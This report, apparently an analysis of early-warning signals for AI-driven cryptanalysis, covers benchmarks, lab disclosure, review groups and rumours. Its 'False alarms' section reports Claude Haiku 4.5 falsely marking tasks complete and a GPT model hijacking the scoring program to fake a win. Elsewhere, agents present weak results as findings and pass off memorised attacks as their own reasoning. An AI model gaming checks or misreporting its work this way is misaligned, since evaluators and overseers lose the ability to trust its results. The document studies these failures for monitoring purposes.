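|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (July) | Several Erdős problems; the Jacobian conjecture (July) | Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (October) |
| Software security | 18 real flaws found in a DARPA contest (August); first three OpenSSL finds by AISLE (September) | 12 OpenSSL flaws (January); flaws in several major cryptographic libraries (April) | More than 5,000 flaws reported by Anthropic (total by November) |
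| Cryptanalysis | Models fail on the most basic ciphers (mid-year) | Attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES (July) | Quantum attack on structured lattices (November); weaknesses in cryptography in use (December) |
| AI research | Time horizon of about an hour (March); progress at Anthropic begins to accelerate (October) | Time horizon of about 12 hours (February) | OpenAI's "research intern" (September); time horizon of up to 27 hours (November) |

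AI produced results in software security before it did in cryptanalysis. AISLE found its first OpenSSL vulnerabilities about ten months before Anthropic published the attacks on HAWK and AES. Publication dates are only a rough guide, but although HAWK's designers already had the attack in June, that explains only about a month of the gap. The cryptanalysis results came at roughly the same time as the first AI solutions to well-known open problems in mathematics.

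Progress in cryptanalysis also came too late to warn that AI was speeding up AI research. METR studied this at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's view that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If the estimate is right, the acceleration began about nine months before the attack on HAWK became public.

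Outsiders cannot fully check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. An indicator that anyone can check is therefore useful even if it changes later than the estimate does.

The attacks on HAWK and AES were an early sign of more serious cryptanalysis. They appeared on 28 July, and on 2 December, 127 days later, the NSA announced weaknesses in cryptography that was in use. Anthropic and OpenAI had found those weaknesses some time before the announcement, so the actual warning time was shorter. Even four months is far too short for organisations that need years to replace an algorithm.

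Cryptanalysis could also give early warning for fields where laboratory work or a need for judgement holds machines back. The time horizons allow a rough estimate of how early the warning would come. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, though at very different levels. If machines can handle tasks *k* times as long in cryptanalysis as in a slower field, the slower field needs log2 *k* doublings to reach the current level of cryptanalysis.

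| Gap between the fields today | Wait if the slower field doubles every 3.6 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 12 months | 23 months |
| 100 times | 24 months | 47 months |
| 1,000 times | 36 months | 70 months |

At the faster rate, even a hundredfold gap gives only two years' notice. The calculation assumes that the trends continue and that human working time is a fair measure of difficulty in both fields. It also leaves out physical work, such as growing cells, which can take weeks even if a model designs the experiment in an afternoon.

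### Do AI companies have a threshold for cryptanalysis?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks that name capabilities serious enough to require extra precautions. None of the 2025 versions had a separate threshold for cryptanalysis. All three companies had thresholds for AI research and also covered biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had thresholds for cyberattack, while Anthropic listed cyber operations as something to investigate, without a formal threshold. The companies revise these documents regularly.

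A model that broke a widely used algorithm could plausibly have crossed a cyber threshold such as OpenAI's, which covered automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES would not have counted, because they affected no system in use. Such a threshold is crossed only by harm or something very close to it, so it cannot serve as an early indicator, which has to detect results that are still harmless.

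In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they test their models' cryptographic capabilities before release. The statement does not specify a result that would make either company delay or restrict a model. Without one, the companies can use the tests to detect a change in capabilities, but the tests do not commit them to any response.

### Is there a growing gap between checkable and open-ended work?

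Cryptanalysis, whose results can be checked, would be a poor guide to other research if machines were improving mainly at tasks with checkable answers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to transform society, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they object that most attempts to measure progress towards it use tasks where success is easy to verify.

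Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence is an experiment they helped run, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that were still unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' own authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results. The team preferred this to anonymous peer review, which is known to be inconsistent. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

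The two agents each had six days and $3,000 to spend on the language model, plus extra computing for experiments. They did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial data sets and presented the weak negative results as findings. When automated reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Both abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. The authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. A second model, in a different scaffold, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

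METR's November tests suggest the same conclusion. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Newsroom America reports that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The strongest reply is that AI can greatly speed up research before it can do the open-ended part. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. Suppose that judgement takes up a share *j* of the work and agents do the rest *s* times as fast. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

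1 / (*j* + (1 − *j*)/*s*).

If judgement is half the work, even infinitely fast agents doing the rest can only double the pace, and if it is a tenth, they can raise the pace at most tenfold. The gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe therefore limits the acceleration, but nobody knows by how much. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that the limit is at least about twofold, if METR has read the redacted evidence correctly.

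It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, though they remain weaker at them. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues covered only two papers at one point in time, so it can show that a gap exists but not whether it is growing or shrinking. Its graders also knew that a machine had written the papers.

The cryptanalytic results do not clearly support either side. Mythos Preview's work on AES had a clear numerical goal, a faster attack, but no program could confirm the result. The model also had a weakness like the one that made the two AI papers fail: it gave up early and tried to switch to an easier target. A researcher who knew what would be worth publishing kept directing it back to the harder one. This gives Kapoor and colleagues some support, since the human supplied the judgement, but doing so took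 only a few short messages.

The AES attack also cost roughly $100,000 in model use, more than 30 times the budget for each AI paper. A larger budget might not have helped the agents working on the papers, which left half of theirs unspent despite instructions encouraging them to use it. A researcher stepped in during the AES work but not during the paper experiment, so the experiment cannot show whether intervention would have helped.

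Kapoor and colleagues also argue that AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. In cryptography, slow adaptation mostly hurts defenders, who need years to replace an algorithm that an attacker can exploit at once. Biology differs because an attacker also has to acquire materials and do laboratory work.

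## What monitoring would detect the trend?

The most direct way to look for early signs of dangerous cryptanalysis is to test every new model on breaking the same set of ciphers and compare the scores. Published attacks and AI laboratories' records can reveal progress that these tests miss.

### Testing the models

An early benchmark, *AICrypto* (2025), tested 17 models on 135 multiple-choice questions, 150 hacking puzzles and 30 proof problems. The best models matched or surpassed human experts at recalling facts, exploiting simple flaws and writing formal proofs, but struggled with precise calculation and multi-step plans. People design hacking puzzles to be solvable, so high scores on them are weak evidence that a model could break real ciphers.

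CryptanalysisBench, which Fluri and colleagues released in July 2026, uses real schemes. Its 191 tasks cover six families of primitives: hash functions, block ciphers, ciphers that also detect tampering, two kinds of public-key encryption, and signatures. The benchmark has three parts:

- Tier 1 contains 49 schemes that people have already broken in practice.
- Tier 2 contains 142 schemes with almost no known practical attacks. Models try them at full strength and in weakened versions labelled easy, medium and hard.
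- The challenge set contains shortened versions of seven established ciphers from Tier 2, including seven-round AES. The best known attacks on these versions would take too long to run.

In each task, an agent reads the scheme's source code and writes a program to attack it. A separate program holds the secret key and answers only the requests that the rules allow. Fluri and colleagues then run the attack again with fresh keys, so an agent cannot pass with a persuasive argument alone. In some tasks, the attack only has to identify which of two messages the other program encrypted, so guessing would be right half the time. To pass those tasks, the attack must win at least 17 of 20 games. Random guessing would do that about once in 800 attempts.

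The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model broke. The models had two hours per task, except in the last column.

| Tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos 5, 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 65.3 | 73.5 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 85.7 | 95.9 |
| Tier 2, easy | 14.3 | 22.1 | 17.1 | 19.3 | 35.7 | 48.6 |
| Tier 2, medium | 9.3 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 23.6 | 30.7 |
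| Tier 2, hard | 8.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 16.9 | 22.5 |
| Tier 2, full strength | 4.4 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 8.9 | 15.6 |

The finished attack program gets another two hours on eight processor cores. At a billion operations a second per core, that allows about 2^46 operations. Most of the hard versions are meant to need between 2^60 and 2^80, so a model can break them only by finding a shortcut or exploiting a mistake.

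Most of the wins on the hard versions came from mistakes in the designers' sample code or in how Fluri and colleagues had weakened the scheme, which they did using Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 found genuine weaknesses in about eight of the hard versions, and the other models found them in about one each. That gap is much wider than the gap in scores, so anyone who tracks the benchmark should count genuine weaknesses separately.

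The benchmark could have given useful warning if it had existed earlier. A tester who compared Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.6 in early 2026 would have seen the number of broken Tier 1 schemes more than triple, months before Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and AES. The share of wins that exploited the design rather than just the sample code also rose, from just over half for Sonnet 4.5 to about four-fifths for Mythos 5.

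GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, broke 32 of the schemes, slightly more than Opus 4.6. Scores for downloadable models are worth tracking separately, because a company cannot withdraw such a model or monitor how people use it.

### Memorised answers, unsolved tasks and refusals

Nearly all the Tier 1 attacks are old and public, so a model may have memorized them in training. On FEAL-4, a textbook example, the Claude models named the standard attack before reading far into the code. Fluri and colleagues told the agents not to look up attacks, and found no such searches in the logs. But the instruction may lead a model to present a memorized attack as its own reasoning. On one cipher, Mythos 5 wrote that known attacks existed but that it had to "work from first principles".

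To separate knowing an attack from carrying it out, the team reran Tier 1 with a description of the known attack in the agent's folder. Opus 4.8 improved from 36 schemes to 45, Sonnet 5 from 37 to 40, and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44. Not knowing the attack therefore explained few of Sonnet 5's and Mythos 5's failures, although the agents often ignored the description. The experiment cannot show how many of the original successes came from memory. A better test uses attacks published after the model's training data ends, as with AIMer. Such tasks become less reliable over time because newer models may have been trained on the papers.

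With 16 hours per task, Mythos 5 broke 47 of the 49 Tier 1 schemes, so even a far better model could add only two. Tier 2 still has many unsolved tasks, but nobody knows how many can be solved. If Tier 2 scores level off, the models may have stopped improving, or they may have found every weakness that a practical attack can exploit.

Fluri and colleagues suggest replacing solved versions with stronger ones. This works only if the difficulty rises in small steps, and for AES it does not. The best known attacks take about 2^16 operations on five rounds, 2^40 on six and 2^100 on seven. A model could make an enormous advance by cutting the seven-round figure from 2^100 to 2^60, and the benchmark still could not run the attack. The team therefore hopes to write the rules in a formal proof language, so that software can check attacks that are too large to run.

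Testers also need access to the models. Fluri and colleagues could not evaluate GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because safeguards blocked the work, and they got access to Mythos 5 only by collaborating with Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic said in July that it would keep using the benchmark to track progress, but no later scores appear to be public. The stronger safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December could lead outsiders to mistake a model's refusal for inability.

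### What the public record can measure

Researchers publish many attacks that would take too long to run, so a record of the best published attack on each scheme can cover progress that the benchmark misses. Fluri and colleagues compiled one for their challenge set, as it stood before Anthropic's July results:

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Full rounds | Time | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
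| AES-128 | 7 | 10 | 2^99 | 2^97 |
| ChaCha | 7 | 20 | 2^148.2 | 2^127.7 |
| Katan-32 | 124 | 254 | 2^76 | 2^31 |
| Present-80 | 29 | 31 | 2^78.9 | 2^63.9 |
| Simon-32/64 | 23 | 32 | 2^61.8 | 2^31.2 |
| Speck-32/64 | 14 | 22 | 2^60.6 | 2^30.3 |
| Skinny-64/64 | 17 | 32 | 2^61.8 | 2^59.5 |

No single column is a reliable measure of danger. The attack on 29 rounds of Present-80 is only about twice as fast as trying all 2^80 keys, and the attacker needs encryptions of about 95% of all possible message blocks. Yet Present-80 looks closest to failure if we count only unbroken rounds, because it has just two.

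The choice of measure also affects how the July attacks on AES and LEA look:

| Attack | Rounds | Messages or pairs needed | Time | Practical to run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128, 2013 | 7 of 10 | 2^105 | 2^99 | No |
| AES-128, July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 2^105 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | No |
| LEA, best before July 2026 | 13 of 24 | 2^98 | 2^86 | No |
| LEA, July 2026 | 13 of 24 | Under 2^30 | Under an hour on a desktop computer | Yes |

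Both advances would have shown up in the time the attacks take, but not in the number of rounds. Someone who tracked only time might still have overlooked the main difference between them. The AES attack became faster but is still impossible to carry out, while the LEA attack went from theoretical to practical.

The AES attack is faster than the one in the challenge-set table but needs 256 times as many messages. A useful record would therefore list rounds, time, data and memory for every attack, and state whether anyone has run it.

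Withdrawals from standards contests are easy to count, but they are rare and come late. HAWK's designers knew of the attack in June, yet NIST still listed the scheme as a candidate on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the designers withdrew it later that day. A withdrawal is evidence of progress in AI only if a model did much of the work of finding the attack.

For challenge problems such as the RSA numbers, the record should include the computing time, to separate better methods from larger computers.

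Papers that credit AI are harder to count consistently. Nigel Smart credited ChatGPT as an author, for example, while Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass credited it only as an aid. As more cryptographers use language models routinely, the count will rise even if the models contribute no more to each paper.

Second-hand accounts can also lose important details. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) gives the impression that Anthropic found the HAWK and AES attacks by running the benchmark, although they came from separate projects. The OECD's AI incident monitor covers the July results in *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), but its AI-generated summary gives no figure for how much security either algorithm lost.

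### What only the laboratories know

Readers of a published attack usually cannot tell how many other attempts failed. Suppose a laboratory publishes two attacks in spring after trying 40 ciphers, and two more in autumn after trying four. The number of published attacks has not changed, but the success rate has risen from 5% to 50%.

The amount of human help matters for the same reason. If specialists had to supply the mathematics for one attack, and a later model found an equally strong one after a few short prompts, the later model would be much more capable. Anthropic published the main prompts from its AES project, which gives researchers something to compare future projects with. For each project, a laboratory could record:

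- who chose the target and the general method
- how many messages people sent to the model, and whether any contained mathematics
- how much computation the whole search used, including abandoned runs
- which targets the model failed on, and how long it tried.

If Anthropic had stopped when Mythos Preview first gave up on AES, a simple list of results would have included AES among the ciphers that resisted attack.

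Laboratories have reasons to keep these records private. A list of failures would save competitors work, and a detailed account of a success could help attackers. Summary figures would reveal less and could still let outsiders follow the trend. For example, a company could publish the number of targets, the success rate and the median cost without naming any cipher.

### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

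In its assessment of Anthropic's lattice papers, CIRG urged AI laboratories to share much of this information. CIRG made this a request because it has no known power to require disclosure.

CIRG says its role is to review advances in cryptanalysis and advise on how to disclose a break, inform the people affected and prepare for future failures. Its 21 members serve in a personal capacity. They include Matthew Green and Ryan Williams, who led the outside check of OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and several lattice specialists.

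The group became widely known at the end of November, when Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, shared its website. Weis later clarified that CIRG was independent of the company. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that the website did not explain how the group chooses incidents, how it will publish its findings or whether it has any formal authority.

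CIRG published its lattice assessment on 30 November, the same day as Anthropic's papers. It estimated the computing resources the attack would need at real key sizes and showed that the attack was far from practical, which was what users most needed to know. A panel like this can turn a difficult theorem into advice within two weeks, but only if a laboratory chooses to share the theorem. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention CIRG in their December statement about the undisclosed weaknesses.

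### How much notice did outsiders get?

HAWK's designers learned of the attack in June, four to eight weeks before the public did. Several members of CIRG received the lattice papers on 16 November, 14 days before publication. Anthropic and OpenAI say they promptly reported the December weaknesses to the US government, but they have not said when. The public learned of the weaknesses on 2 December but still does not know which algorithms they affect.

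A public statement by Anthropic puts a limit on part of that delay. On 28 July, the company described the attacks in its HAWK and AES papers as the strongest it had found so far. If that was accurate, and if Anthropic would have counted a weakness in widely used cryptography as stronger, it found its share of the December weaknesses after that date, at most 127 days before the NSA's announcement. OpenAI has made no comparable statement.

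Of these three cases, only the one that affects cryptography in use still has secret details, so public records are least complete for the most serious findings. Models also improve while a finding is secret. If their time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a four-month-old result comes from models with less than half the time horizon of current ones.

### What can silence tell us?

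In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that the release worried some of the world's leading cryptographers. Birch noted that none of the results were in cryptography.

That absence is surprising only if the model tried a fair number of cryptographic problems. Suppose OpenAI published every success, and each paper had the same independent chance of being about cryptography. A list of 376 papers would then contain no cryptography about 2% of the time if that chance was 1%, and about 69% of the time if it was 0.1%.

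The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* has since reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. If researchers follow that instruction, outsiders will learn nothing about what the models can do from a lack of new results. According to the December statement, OpenAI still tests its models' cryptographic abilities before release, so the company may still learn more than outsiders.

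Birch compares the problem with the Zimmermann telegram of 1917. British codebreakers had read a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance. To show it to the United States without revealing that they could read German codes, they made it look as if it had leaked from the Mexican telegraph company. Anyone who secretly breaks a cipher has a similar reason to hide it. AI companies also have a reason to speak up, because they depend on the same encryption as everyone else, and two of them did so in December.

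Regular reporting would make silence more informative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a laboratory has found a serious weakness, and that it would disclose one only 10% of the time. If it announces nothing, the chance that it has found one falls only to about 18%. If it would disclose 90% of the time, silence lowers the chance to about 2%. But a laboratory that reported every quarter and then missed a report would alert everyone, including attackers, that it might have found something.

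### False alarms

Models sometimes report success when they have failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 often marked a benchmark task as complete after submitting something that was not an attack, such as an all-zero key. In an earlier version of CryptanalysisBench, a GPT model hijacked the program that ran the games and faked a win, which the scoring system accepted. Testers can catch the first problem by running each submission with fresh keys. To prevent the second, they have to keep the scoring system out of the agent's reach.

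Errors take longer to find in an attack that nobody can run than in one that can be tested. Even specialists make them, and organisations that had acted at once on Yilei Chen's faulty 2024 paper would have abandoned lattice cryptography needlessly.

Knowing exactly what has been checked also helps. The Hacker News noted that Anthropic thanked HAWK's designers for helping to verify the attack, but did not say whether they had reviewed the proof, run the program or both. A monitor could mark every claim as unchecked at first, then record who reviewed the argument, whether a proof checker accepted it and whether an independent team ran the attack.

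Rumours are harder to assess because they often contain nothing to check. In November 2026, people on social media speculated that AI laboratories had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which could break RSA. Otto reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase found no public confirmation of this and no specific information about an immediate practical threat. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation* that the speculation grew after a series of mathematical results from AI, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that Weis's post about CIRG unintentionally added to it. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of CIRG, said that some of the rumours were exaggerated and others "flat out wrong".

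Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found real weaknesses but did not name the algorithms, so we cannot tell from their statement whether the rumour about factoring was true. People who dismissed every rumour were wrong to assume that the laboratories had found nothing, but the rumours were not a reliable guide to which systems to protect.

Financial markets were no better informed. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled them. After the companies' reassuring statement on 5 December, the price of bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 but lost that gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The statement did not address whether the weaknesses affect bitcoin's signatures.

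### Comparing the signals

The most useful early signal would probably come from testing every new model, including unreleased ones, on a set of unsolved tasks of increasing difficulty. Laboratories' records of effort and failures would help testers tell whether a higher score reflects better models or more attempts.

| Signal | Who holds it | Likely delay | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on schemes with known attacks | Anyone with access to the model | Days after access, unless safeguards block the test | Memorised attacks; almost no room for higher scores |
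| Scores on weakened schemes | Anyone with access to the model | Days after access, unless safeguards block the test | Mistakes in the weakened versions; tasks with no solution |
| Best published attack on each scheme | The public | Weeks or months after discovery | Different units; missing secret attacks |
| Withdrawal of a candidate standard | Designers and standards bodies | At least four weeks after the designers learned of the attack, for HAWK | Few cases; people may have found the attack |
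| Solved challenge problems | The public | Short, if the solver publishes | More computing power mistaken for a better method |
| Papers that credit AI | The public | Weeks or months after discovery | Inconsistent credit |
| Computation, failed attempts and human prompts | AI laboratories | Unknown, with no regular publication | Selective reporting; half-hearted attempts counted as failures |
| Assessment by outside cryptographers | CIRG and similar groups | Two weeks for the lattice papers | Only covers what laboratories share |
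| Government warnings | Security agencies | Unknown for the December weaknesses | Vague about which systems are at risk |
| Rumours and market prices | The public | Hours | Exaggeration; no evidence to check |
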